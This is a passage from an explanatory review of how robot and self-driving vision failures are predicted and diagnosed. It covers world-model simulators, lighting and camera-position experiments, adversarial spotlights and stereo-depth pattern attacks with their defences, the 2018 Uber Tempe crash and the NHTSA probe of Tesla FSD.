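The rank correlation measures how well the method ordered the factors from most to least harmful, where 1 is a perfect order. The mean error is the average gap between predicted and measured success rates, so 0.10 means 10 percentage points. With only 20 trials per factor, even perfect predictions could miss the measured rates by about 9 points on average. The hybrid policy's error is therefore close to the smallest this experiment could detect, while the other policy's error is about twice as large.

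These figures depend on k and on the number of nominal images used for comparison. Across 15 combinations of these settings, the mean error for the hybrid policy ranged from 0.10 to 0.23, and the rank correlation from 0.49 to 0.79. The headline result is at the favourable end of both ranges. An engineer without hardware results would not know which settings to choose, and so might get less accurate predictions.

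The hybrid policy's error rose to 0.20 with real photographs, even though they contain no editing flaws. This may be partly because there were only about 20 photographs per factor, compared with 100 edited images. For the plain diffusion policy, the usual threshold flagged most of the photographs, so Majumdar and colleagues recalculated it as if nominal success were 80%. The link between anomalies and failures is thus imperfect even when the images are real.

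RoboART still correctly predicted that changing the table height would reduce the policy's success far more than having a person stand close to the table. A height change of a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. The sensitivity to table height would have been hard to guess, because the policy's training had included objects in many positions.

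Majumdar and colleagues also used the predictions to decide what training data to collect. They recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where RoboART predicted the hybrid policy would perform worst: blue light, a blue mat and the changed table height. Further training on a mixture of old and new data raised success in those conditions by a factor of two to seven. Success also rose by a factor of two to five under other colours of light and mat, for which they had collected no new data. They did not compare this with training on an equal number of demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so it is unknown how much RoboART's choice of conditions helped.

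### Predicting harm without explaining it

A correct prediction about table height doesn't explain why the arm fails. A higher table makes objects look larger to the overhead camera and shortens the distance the gripper must descend. The policy might misjudge where an object is, or it might locate the object correctly and still descend by the usual distance. An anomaly rate doesn't show which error occurred.

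To imitate a new table height, the image editor first changed the colour of the mat, and a program then enlarged the part of the picture that showed the table. The high anomaly rate could therefore come from the colour, the enlargement or both. Making each change separately would show which one moved the embedding, but finding the cause of the failed grasps would still require trials on the arm.

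The lighting edits were also imperfect because they tinted the image without moving the shadows as a real lamp would. The editor changed the overhead and wrist images separately, so a new object might not have the same shape or position in both. RoboART can't predict the effect of a change that the cameras can't see, such as a heavier object with the same appearance. It also uses only the first image of each attempt, so it can miss errors that build up as the robot moves.

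### Running a policy in generated video

A world model, which learns to predict what will happen next from the current scene and the robot's actions, can simulate a whole attempt at a task. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) trained Google's video generator Veo 2 further on recordings of robots. Each time the policy chooses its next movements, Veo generates what the robot's four cameras would record during them, and the policy then acts on those images. Errors can therefore build up as they do on a real robot.

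To test a new condition, the researchers edited one overhead image and used a separate version of Veo 2 to generate the other three camera views from it, which made the views less likely to conflict. They tested eight versions of a VLA on five tasks for a two-armed robot and checked the results against more than 1,600 real trials. For the edited scenes, they recreated the changes with real objects.

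In ordinary scenes, the generated videos ranked the eight policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. The researchers then used the strongest policy to compare four changes to the scene: a coloured cloth in the background, a small toy, a large toy, and an unfamiliar object to pick up. The simulator predicted that the toys would hurt performance the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most, which broadly matched the real trials.

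The simulator's ranking of the four factors had a mean maximum rank violation of 0.06 when compared with the real ranking. This metric takes, for each factor, the largest gap in real success rate between it and any factor that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps. One swapped pair whose real success rates differed by 12 points would produce that value. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but four unrelated pairs of numbers would have a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. The simulator also compared five policies under each change, and did so well for the cloth and the toys but less clearly for unfamiliar objects, which all the policies handled poorly. Lighting and camera position were not among the four changes, so the study provides no direct evidence about them.

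Unlike an anomaly rate, generated video can suggest why a failure happened. In one video, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana. Many failures with unfamiliar objects followed this pattern, which suggests that the robot had trouble following the instruction rather than grasping the object. The researchers also used the simulator for scenes that would be dangerous to set up. In one, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. Both behaviours recurred when the researchers recreated the scenes with props.

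The simulated attempts lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. People scored the videos. Automatic scoring would be faster, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that it adds the scorer's errors to those of the world model.

### World models that turn failures into successes

Unlike Veo, whose predictions were too pessimistic, many world models overestimate success. They learn largely from successful demonstrations, so they may generate a success whatever the robot does. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a case in which the robot should have failed to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed a clean lift. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which made weak and strong policies look more alike.

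Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this bias directly. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by opening the gripper too early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. They then gave the same actions to a published world model that scores how well an attempt will go. On one LIBERO suite, it gave 79% of the 484 failures a score above 0.5. In random pairs of one success and one failure, the success scored higher 49.7% of the time, no better than chance.

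Training on altered actions from that suite, paired with their real results, reduced the share of failures scored above 0.5 to 30% and raised the chance of ranking a success above a failure to 74.3%. However, 38% of successes were wrongly scored as failures, compared with 31% after the same amount of training on the original data. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a related improvement in generated video, where training on counterfactual examples cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

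A lower rate of false successes can be misleading by itself. On LIBERO-10, a suite of longer tasks, the published model in Xu and colleagues' study scored only 2.5% of failures above 0.5 because it predicted failure for nearly everything. It also scored more than 99% of successes at or below 0.5.

### Do generated failures match real ones?

A simulator can predict the right success rate but the wrong failures. If a real arm drops a cloth and the simulated arm reaches for the wrong object, both attempts count as failures, but they need different fixes. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether seven world models, not including Veo, reproduced the kind of failure, the stage at which it happened, and the conditions that caused it.

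Their largest test used 20 tasks for two-armed robots in the simulator RoboTwin. They ran five policies 50 times per task, both in RoboTwin and in the world models, from matching starting scenes. They also repeated the RoboTwin runs to measure how much results varied by chance.

Two experts sorted the failures into planning failures, such as choosing the wrong object, and execution failures, such as dropping the right one. The world models' estimates of how often each kind occurred were wrong by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. Repeated runs in RoboTwin differed by only 6.1 points, so chance can't explain most of the error.

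The world models were worse at showing where in a task the policies failed. For each stage, Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation across the five policies between failure rates in the world model and in RoboTwin. The average correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, compared with 0.90 for repeated runs in RoboTwin. The model that best matched overall success, with a correlation of 0.60, reached only 0.05 for stages. In one task, which required arranging blocks by size, a policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of RoboTwin attempts and while placing it in 16%. In one world model, these figures were 6% and 46%, which would lead an engineer to work on placing when the main problem was grasping.

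To find sharp changes in success, Zhang and colleagues also varied an object's position, orientation or size in small steps. They chose 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. For one policy, turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%. Of seven world models, four predicted a rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

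Across all seven models and 60 pairs, 95.2% of the predicted changes were smaller than the real ones. This is partly because the pairs were chosen for their sharp changes, and a prediction can hardly exceed a fall from 100% to 0%. Zhang and colleagues measured success again with new random seeds after choosing the pairs, so the sharp changes were not due to chance. The models also often got the direction of the change wrong. The best model for each factor identified the worse condition in 68.5% of pairs for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size.

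These results are compatible with the Veo study's. That study compared broad kinds of change over many scenes, while WorldFailBench looked for steep drops between neighbouring conditions and for the details of each failure. A world model may be good enough for choosing which factor to test first but still unreliable for locating the exact setting at which a robot starts to fail.

### Finding the errors that change a prediction

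As with perception errors, only some of a world model's mistakes affect the task. A tablecloth with the wrong pattern may be harmless, but a slightly misplaced gripper may lead the model to predict a grasp where the real robot would miss. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the errors that affect the task.

The method starts with a recording of a real attempt and a world model that predicts a different result. At chosen steps, it replaces what happened with what the world model predicts, continues the attempt from there, and checks whether the result changes. To avoid testing every combination of steps, it divides the recording into blocks, discards those that have no effect, and divides the rest again. It then uses Shapley values to assign each remaining step a share of the difference in results.

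In one test, a program played the video game Pong, with the ordinary game as the world model and a version whose screen went black at 15 random steps as the real world. The blackouts reduced the program's score from 21 to 15, but only two of them caused the drop. One was at step 536, although the program did not lose the point until step 600. Comparing images from the two versions would have flagged all 15 blackouts, and looking just before the lost point would have missed the blackout at step 536.

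Li and colleagues also tested two learned world models, one of which generated Pong. In 14 attempts where that model predicted the wrong score, they inserted real events into the generated game until the prediction was right. This took an average of 2.7 insertions when they used their method to choose the steps, and 6.0 when they started with the steps where the images differed most.

The other model predicted the movements of a simulated robot arm handling a cube. In one attempt the arm dropped the cube, but the model predicted that it would pick the cube up again. Correcting a single block of five steps brought the prediction close to the real result. The researchers divided each of 45 failed attempts into ten blocks, but correcting fewer than five blocks repaired only 18 of the attempts.

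For the robot arm, this procedure explains why the world model wrongly predicted a success, but not why the arm dropped the cube. In Pong, it did identify the cause of the poor play, because the blackouts were the only difference between the two versions of the game. Li and colleagues tested their method only in games and simulations. On a physical robot, a learned world model would differ from reality in many ways at once.

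## Experiments with physical robots and cameras

Simulators and world models generate the images that a policy receives, so they can leave out the effects of a real lens, sensor and exposure routine. Trials on a physical robot include these effects, which can be large. When Cowling cut the light in a room by a factor of 11.5 in November 2026, the images from the robot's cameras hardly got darker.

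### Dimming the room around an SO-101 arm

Cowling trained four policies to use a low-cost SO-101 arm to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket, leaving two red balls on the table. SmolVLA and π0.5 are VLAs, while ACT and Diffusion Policy take no written instruction. All four learned from the same 50 demonstrations, recorded at about 500 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface). Each policy then attempted the task from the same ten ball positions at about 519 lux and, a day later, at about 45 lux.

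| Policy | Successes in normal light | Successes in low light |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| SmolVLA | 2/10 | 1/10 |
| Diffusion Policy | 6/10 | 7/10 |
| π0.5 | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| All four | 20/40 | 19/40 |

The overall change was −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −23 to +19. Cowling puts the probability of an average drop of 20 points or more at 2.4%, and of 10 points or more at 19%, so a large drop is unlikely, but a moderate one could have gone undetected.

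Mean image brightness fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. Pixel values are not proportional to light, so these figures need converting. With the usual correction, an exponent of 2.2, the wrist camera's images recorded

1 − (130.4 / 161.6)^2.2 = 38%

less light, although the light reaching that camera had fallen by about 90%. The front camera's images recorded 7% less.

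Automatic exposure probably compensated for the dimmer light by lengthening the exposure or amplifying the signal. Cowling checked the settings after the low-light trials and found both cameras in automatic-exposure mode. Longer exposures can blur a moving arm or slow the frame rate, but the video showed no evidence of extra blur and only slightly more repeated frames. The video could not show whether the images became noisier, because compression removes most of the noise.

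The policies therefore never had to work from dark images, so their steady success doesn't show that they could. In normal light, at 519 lux, the front camera's images were 47% more saturated than the training images, while those at 45 lux matched them closely. A lux reading is a poor guide to the images a policy receives, yet researchers often use one to define a test. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which used the same task and the same four policies, defined its dim condition as 117 to 394 lux and ran its main comparison in that range as a planned test of robustness.

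The role of automatic exposure remains an inference, because Cowling ran no trials with the exposure locked. A direct test would compare bright and dim rooms, with automatic and locked exposure in each. If automatic exposure protects the policy, dimming should harm performance much more when the exposure is locked. The low light also came from screened daylight instead of lamps, so its colour and direction changed along with its brightness. One person scored every rollout and knew its condition, and SmolVLA had only two baseline successes, which left little room to measure a decline.

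*E-VLA* (2026) reports an experiment closer to the missing test. A policy on a similar arm, the SO100, worked from images taken with a 10-millisecond exposure. It scored 100% at 75 lux, 80% at 40, 35% at 30 and 0% at 25, which shows how quickly a policy can fail once the images themselves become dark. The cameras and policies differed from Cowling's, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of exposure.

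### Why studies disagree about lighting

Cowling notes that lighting was among the easier factors in Factor World's real-robot tests but among the most damaging in The Colosseum's simulated ones. He suggests that the camera may be part of the reason, since a simulated test changes the finished image directly. *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (2026) similarly points out that the effect of a physical change in light also depends on sensor noise and on a camera response that is not proportional to the light.

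But changing the image directly does not always do much harm. *M-WAM* (2026) multiplied image brightness by 0.3 in simulation, with no camera to compensate, and the comparison policies lost only 7 to 12 percentage points.

Real-robot tests also disagree with one another. *Event-VLA* (2026) tested two vision-language-action models in low light. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), researchers switched off the light in the evenly lit enclosure that houses their benchmark's robot arm. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026), Sharma, Niu and colleagues compared vision encoders, including their own CAIP and the older MVP, on a two-armed robot. They either dimmed the lamps around the robot or added a bulb that cast shadows, and their scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks.

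| Test | Change in light | Policy or encoder | Success before | Success after | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowling | Room light cut 11.5 times | Four policies | 50.0% | 47.5% | 40 |
| *Event-VLA* | Low light | π0 | 75.0% | 55.0% | 40 |
| *Event-VLA* | Low light | OpenVLA-OFT | 70.0% | 57.5% | 40 |
| *VLA-REPLICA* | Enclosure light off | ACT, folding a towel | 60% | 7% | 15 |
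| Sharma and colleagues | Lamps dimmed | CAIP | 81.3% | 43.1% | 36 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Bulb added, with shadows | CAIP | 81.3% | 51.4% | 36 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Lamps dimmed | MVP | 52.1% | 17.4% | 36 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Bulb added, with shadows | MVP | 52.1% | 5.6% | 36 |

Chance accounts for some of the spread in these results. The 12.5-point loss for OpenVLA-OFT has a standard error of about 11 points, so it is consistent with no effect. Chance can't easily explain the towel result, where ACT fell from nine successes in 15 attempts to one. In Cowling's ball task, the same kind of policy lost one success in ten.

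Experimenters have tested a few of the other explanations. Sharma and colleagues changed only the encoder and kept the robot, training data, starting positions and rest of the policy the same. Under the added bulb, the success rate fell by about nine-tenths for the policy with MVP and by a little over a third for the one with CAIP, so the encoder clearly affects how much the added light hurts performance.

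*On Bringing Robots Home* (Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues, 2023) also provides some direct evidence about shadows. The researchers tested a mobile robot in ten homes around New York, using a phone as its camera. The phone made day and night views look almost the same, much as automatic exposure seems to have done for Cowling. But when the arm's shadow fell across an air fryer, the robot failed to open it. The failures stopped when the researchers turned on an overhead light, but the light also changed the overall brightness, so the test did not isolate the effect of the shadow. In another home, the robot pulled a table successfully despite strong shadows.

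A camera's exposure setting applies to the whole image, so it can offset a uniformly dim room but not a shadow over half the table. This would explain some of the disagreement among these experiments, but not the large loss Sharma and colleagues measured when they dimmed the lamps. They don't report whether their cameras adjusted exposure automatically, and none of the experiments compares automatic with locked exposure on the same robot.

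Two other studies suggest why changes in lighting sometimes cause failures. In *ThinkingVLA* (2026), coloured light did the most harm in tasks where the robot had to pick out particular blocks, whose appearance changed with the light. *RoboLight* (2026) reports that errors in a policy's predictions were associated with failures at each stage of the task, which suggests that the policy misjudged where objects were. The researchers caution that with only 20 rollouts per task for each change in light, differences in how people placed the objects may have influenced the result.

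### Does a steady output mean a robust policy?

In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe their online service, which lets outside teams test policies on ten physical robots. They deliberately leave some lighting changes and camera drift uncontrolled. They argue that vision-language-action models (VLAs), with their billions of parameters, are inherently robust, and that background changes and partial occlusion do not hamper them.

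To support this, they took one input from a typical run, altered or corrupted its images in several ways, and compared the model's outputs, which largely matched. The experiment involved no rollouts, so it shows only that the policy's next movements stayed similar at one moment. It doesn't show whether the robot would have finished its task. Small early differences can still end in failure, as they did when Suh and colleagues froze a wrist camera. Steady outputs can also mean that a policy ignores part of its input, as OpenVLA-OFT largely ignored its instructions.

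Evidence from complete rollouts is mixed. With new backgrounds, several models in LIBERO-Plus kept success rates above 90%, while others succeeded less than half as often as before. On Sharma and colleagues' physical robot, adding a red book and a toy tower to the table cut success from 81.3% to 52.8% with CAIP and from 52.1% to 9.7% with MVP. These drops don't refute the claim about VLAs, because the policies used a frozen encoder, learned from at most 200 demonstrations per task, and lacked the broad robot training that VLAs usually receive. Yakefu and colleagues' comparison of outputs doesn't establish the claim either.

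### A spotlight and a defence that removed colour

Lighting can harm performance far more when someone chooses it to cause failures. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* describes FLARE, a method that searches in simulation for a harmful spotlight. It varies the light's colour, intensity, height and beam width, and scores each setting by how far the arm strays from its normal path and whether the task fails. The search needs no access to the policy's weights. The table gives SmolVLA's success rates on three LIBERO suites, each over 500 rollouts.

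| Suite | Normal light | Random spotlights | Spotlight chosen by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial arrangement | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Objects | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Longer tasks | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% |

The arm strayed by as much as 115.5 centimetres, which could make a collision more likely. Random spotlights caused most of the drop in performance, so the weakness did not depend on finding a particular light. OpenVLA was also vulnerable, with success rates between 1.6% and 11.2% under optimised spotlights.

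The researchers tested a common defence by training a second SmolVLA on images with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Under the chosen spotlight, it succeeded 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2% of the time on the three suites, close to its results in normal light. On grey images, the undefended model's success rate fell to 0%, 10% and 0%, but the defended model did about as well as in colour, at 80.1%, 90.5% and 47.8%. It had learned to perform the tasks without using colour, which LIBERO tasks rarely require.

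To test whether this mattered, the researchers had a physical SO-101 arm put a red ball in a bin and, in a second task, pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed. They also tested ChromaGuard, a defence that applies the same random changes but leaves hue alone, so red objects stay red. Each figure comes from 40 trials for the first task and 80 for the second.

| Model | Training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Choice of ball, normal light | Choice of ball, spotlight |
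|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | No defence | 67.5% | 0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| SmolVLA | Random colours | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| SmolVLA | ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| π0.5 | No defence | 77.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| π0.5 | Random colours | 77.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| π0.5 | ChromaGuard | 80.0% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 55.0% |

After training with random colours, SmolVLA chose between the balls almost at chance. In normal light it succeeded in 39 of 80 trials, and in 37 of the 41 failures it grasped the wrong ball. ChromaGuard avoided this problem for SmolVLA. It also helped with the harder choice between a red and a pink object, where success was 82.5% in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight.

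The results for π0.5 are less clear. It often took the wrong ball even without a defence, so the fall from 47.5% to 40.0% could be chance. ChromaGuard protected π0.5 from the spotlight but did not make it follow an instruction about colour. In normal light with the defence, it took the right ball 41 times and the wrong one 39 times.

Both cameras had automatic exposure and automatic white balance switched on, which evidently did not compensate for the spotlight. The experiment also supports training as one reason why lighting results differ. With the same arm and model, the success rate under the spotlight rose from zero to 67.5% when only the training changed. The researchers tried several candidate lights from the simulator on the real robot and used whichever did the most harm, so the failure rates do not describe ordinary rooms.

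### Moving the camera to a new place

Adjusting a camera's exposure cannot correct for a change of viewpoint. In *M-WAM*'s simulated tests, raising the cameras by five centimetres lowered the comparison policies' scores by 39 to 57 percentage points, several times as much as darkening the images did.

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* reports physical trials of the same problem. With three cameras running at once, the researchers recorded 70 demonstrations each of putting a battery in a box, taking headphones off a stand, and closing a laptop. They trained two versions of π0.5 on these recordings, one with ordinary training and the other with an added penalty whenever two views of the same moment led to different predicted actions. In the tests, they gave each policy images from only one camera and masked the wrist camera so that it could not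 supply a familiar view.

With the three camera positions used in training, the robot succeeded in 80 of 90 rollouts after ordinary training and 79 of 90 after training with the added penalty. The researchers then used three camera positions that were not in the training data.

| New camera position | Ordinary training | With consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Further away | 20/30 | 24/30 |
| Rotated around the table | 17/30 | 23/30 |
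| Higher and looking more steeply down | 11/30 | 20/30 |
| All three | 48/90 | 67/90 |

Even for a robot trained on three views, moving the camera cut the success rate from 89% to 53% (95% interval 43–63%). The penalty raised it to 74% (65–82%). The size of the loss depended on the task. With the penalty, the robot closed the laptop in all 30 attempts from new camera positions but took the headphones off their stand in only 14. It mostly failed at the headphone task during the final alignment of the gripper, when the new views hid the thin headband and made depth hard to judge.

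The simulated results only partly match those from the physical robot. In simulation, the penalty improved results at camera distances and rotations left out of the training data, but worsened them at a new height. On the physical robot, the gain was largest at the higher camera position. The two experiments used different training views, so the penalty's effect at a new height may depend on which other heights the training data covered.

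### When stripes change the measured distance

Some robots measure depth directly, and this introduces a different kind of error. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and finds the same point in both. The closer an object is, the further it shifts between the pictures. If the lenses are a distance B apart, the focal length is f pixels and the shift is d pixels, the object's distance is

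Z = fB / d.

The software finds d by looking for the shift at which the two pictures match best. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repetition interferes with this. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, the matching cost C is about the same at several shifts:

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns), for any whole number n.

As an invented example, suppose fB is 84, so an object seven metres away shifts by 12 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every four pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match almost as well as 12. A shift of 8 pixels would put the object 10.5 metres away, and a shift of 16 would put it 5.25 metres away.

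In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found that repeating patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer on the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera. They found similar weaknesses in two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo with lidar, and a second commercial camera, the Intel RealSense D435. In a real driving test, half a second of exposure to a pattern triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving system. In simulation, the attack worked at up to 40 kilometres per hour.

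Such errors can also happen by accident. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) gives the stripes of a fence as an everyday example. However, the figures above are the largest displacements and don't show how often ordinary fences cause trouble. Repetition alone may have no effect. In one of *DepthVanish*'s tests, the software estimated a distance of 7.1 metres to a patch with a simple repeated pattern that was seven metres away. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also propose a defence that looks for several nearly equal matches and suppresses the doubtful depth values.

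Lidar gives unreliable depth readings for shiny surfaces. In one home where Shafiullah and colleagues tested a robot, the phone's lidar was also unreliable for the dark view through a window. A policy that used the depth readings opened the blinds there in two of ten attempts, while one without them succeeded in all ten. Many VLAs use only colour images, so faulty depth readings cannot affect them directly.

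### Few trials and no exact repeats

A physical trial includes reflections, sensor noise and automatic adjustments that a simulator may omit, but each trial takes a person's time. Cowling calculates that a standard test would detect a fall in success from 70% to 40% only 12% of the time with ten rollouts per condition, and 72% of the time with 40. Even large studies often have few trials per condition. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports about 1,000 real-robot trials, but these covered six kinds of light, two tasks and several methods, which left 20 for each combination. RoboART's 500 trials left about as few for each combination.

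Physical trials also can't be repeated exactly. Cowling accidentally repeated the low-light trials of Diffusion Policy ten minutes after the first set. The policy succeeded seven times out of ten in both sets, but the results matched at only six of the ten ball positions. About 5.8 would have matched by chance if the two sets were unrelated. Researchers could therefore learn very little about the effect of light from a comparison at a single ball position.

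The person who sets up the scene adds further variation. Yakefu and colleagues report that one model's measured success on one task, with the same objects, can swing from 0% to 100% between tests. They compared testers who had recorded the training demonstrations, newcomers, and people with an interest in the model's success. Those with an interest got better results because they learned where to put the objects. To prevent this, Yakefu and colleagues now overlay a reference photograph on the live camera picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. They found that this gave more stable results than relying on experienced testers. They also describe a fair way to compare models, in which the system picks a model at random after the tester has prepared the scene, and the tester doesn't know which one is running.

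## Explaining failures from records of past runs

Some failures are too dangerous or too rare to stage in a trial. When one happens in everyday use, investigators have to work from what the robot recorded at the time. These records come from real conditions, but nobody controlled those conditions. Investigators can use the records to reconstruct a single failure or to look for patterns across many runs.

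### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own sensors and software, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

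Uber gave the investigators the car's data, including a playback of its sensor output, and they used it to build a timeline. The car had a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software reported no sensor faults. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour (71 km/h), and tracked her until the collision, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

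| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
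| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was usually to follow its lane, while unknown objects had no goal. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it kept discarding the evidence that the woman was moving sideways towards the car's lane. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed.

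The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid the collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard when that would only soften an impact.

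The logged speeds make it possible to work out roughly when it became too late to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. At 1.2 seconds the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second, so stopping would have taken at least

19.3² / (2 × 7) = 26.6 metres,

and the car was only about 22 metres from the point of impact. At 2.5 seconds it was about 48 metres away and could have stopped in about 42, even with the software's limit on how abruptly it could apply the brakes. A correct prediction at that moment could therefore have prevented the collision. This conclusion doesn't come from the log alone, since it assumes that the software would have braked immediately and as hard as it was allowed to.

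The NTSB did not name the changing classification as the probable cause. It named the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone, on which she was streaming a television show, had distracted her. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB also listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their growing complacent
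- the woman's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing

The NTSB's findings treat the classification errors as a limitation whose risk Uber had not managed adequately. An engineer repairing the software would have started with the classifier or the path predictor, but the NTSB was examining the whole test programme, which relied on the operator to catch the mistakes that experimental software was expected to make. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Like the braking calculation, this finding is a judgement about what would have happened under different circumstances.

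The crash took place at night, under street lights, but the log is not enough to determine whether darkness contributed to the wrong classifications. All the classifications in the timeline came from radar and lidar, not a camera. Radar and lidar emit their own radio waves and laser light, so darkness is not an obvious explanation. Ruling it out would require knowing how the same software classified the same scene in daylight.

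### Glare, fog and dust on the road

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies only on cameras and requires a driver to supervise it. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, which caused one death and one injury. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

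The alleged defect is in FSD's degradation detection system, which is meant to detect poor camera performance and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

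Tesla concluded from its analysis that a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company also described gaps in how it stored and labelled its data, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The agency asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and why a 2024 update had changed one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. By early December 2026 NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

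These records show that FSD crashes happen in poor visibility, but not how often. Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles doesn't give a failure rate for glare, because nobody knows how far those vehicles drove in glare. NHTSA asked for total mileage by month and driving mode, but not by visibility. Its definition of reduced visibility would also be hard to use for calculating a rate. A condition counts only if the vehicle can't clear it, as wipers clear rain, and if it stops the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. That definition suits a search for a defect, but it excludes every mile of glare that FSD handled well. A failure rate needs a definition that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as one based on the angle of the sun.

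More generally, a file of crashes can at best reveal how often glare was present when a crash occurred, while a driver wants to know how often a crash occurs when glare is present. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(crash | glare) = P(glare | crash) × P(crash) / P(glare).

RoboLab's analysis of camera positions did not need an equivalent of P(glare), because the experimenters tried every position equally often. On the road, P(glare) has to come from driving records. NHTSA also selected these crashes because visibility was poor, so the share that involved glare can't be used to estimate glare's share of FSD crashes in general.

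### When two conditions occur together

Even an accurate failure rate for glare would not prove that glare caused the failures. The sun is low in the morning and evening, when traffic may also be heavier, so traffic could have caused some of them. The same problem can arise with a robot arm.

Suppose a robot arm has made 200 attempts at a task, half of them with sunlight glaring off the table. It failed in 30 of the 100 runs with glare and 15 of the 100 without, so glare appears to double the failure rate. But the log also records whether the camera had shifted from its normal position.

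| Camera | Failures with glare | Failures without glare |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 28 of 80 (35%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Normal | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All runs | 30 of 100 (30%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |

Within each camera position, glare makes no difference to the failure rate. The overall gap appears because the camera had shifted in 80 of the runs with glare but only 20 of those without. Perhaps the sun reaches the table only in the afternoon, when people have usually already bumped into the camera. Statisticians call it confounding when a difference between two groups is caused by something else that differs between them.

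One correction is to calculate what the failure rates would be if both groups had the same mix of camera positions. The camera had shifted in half of all runs, so the adjusted rate with glare is

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 10% = 22.5%.

The adjusted rate without glare is also 22.5%, so the apparent effect disappears.

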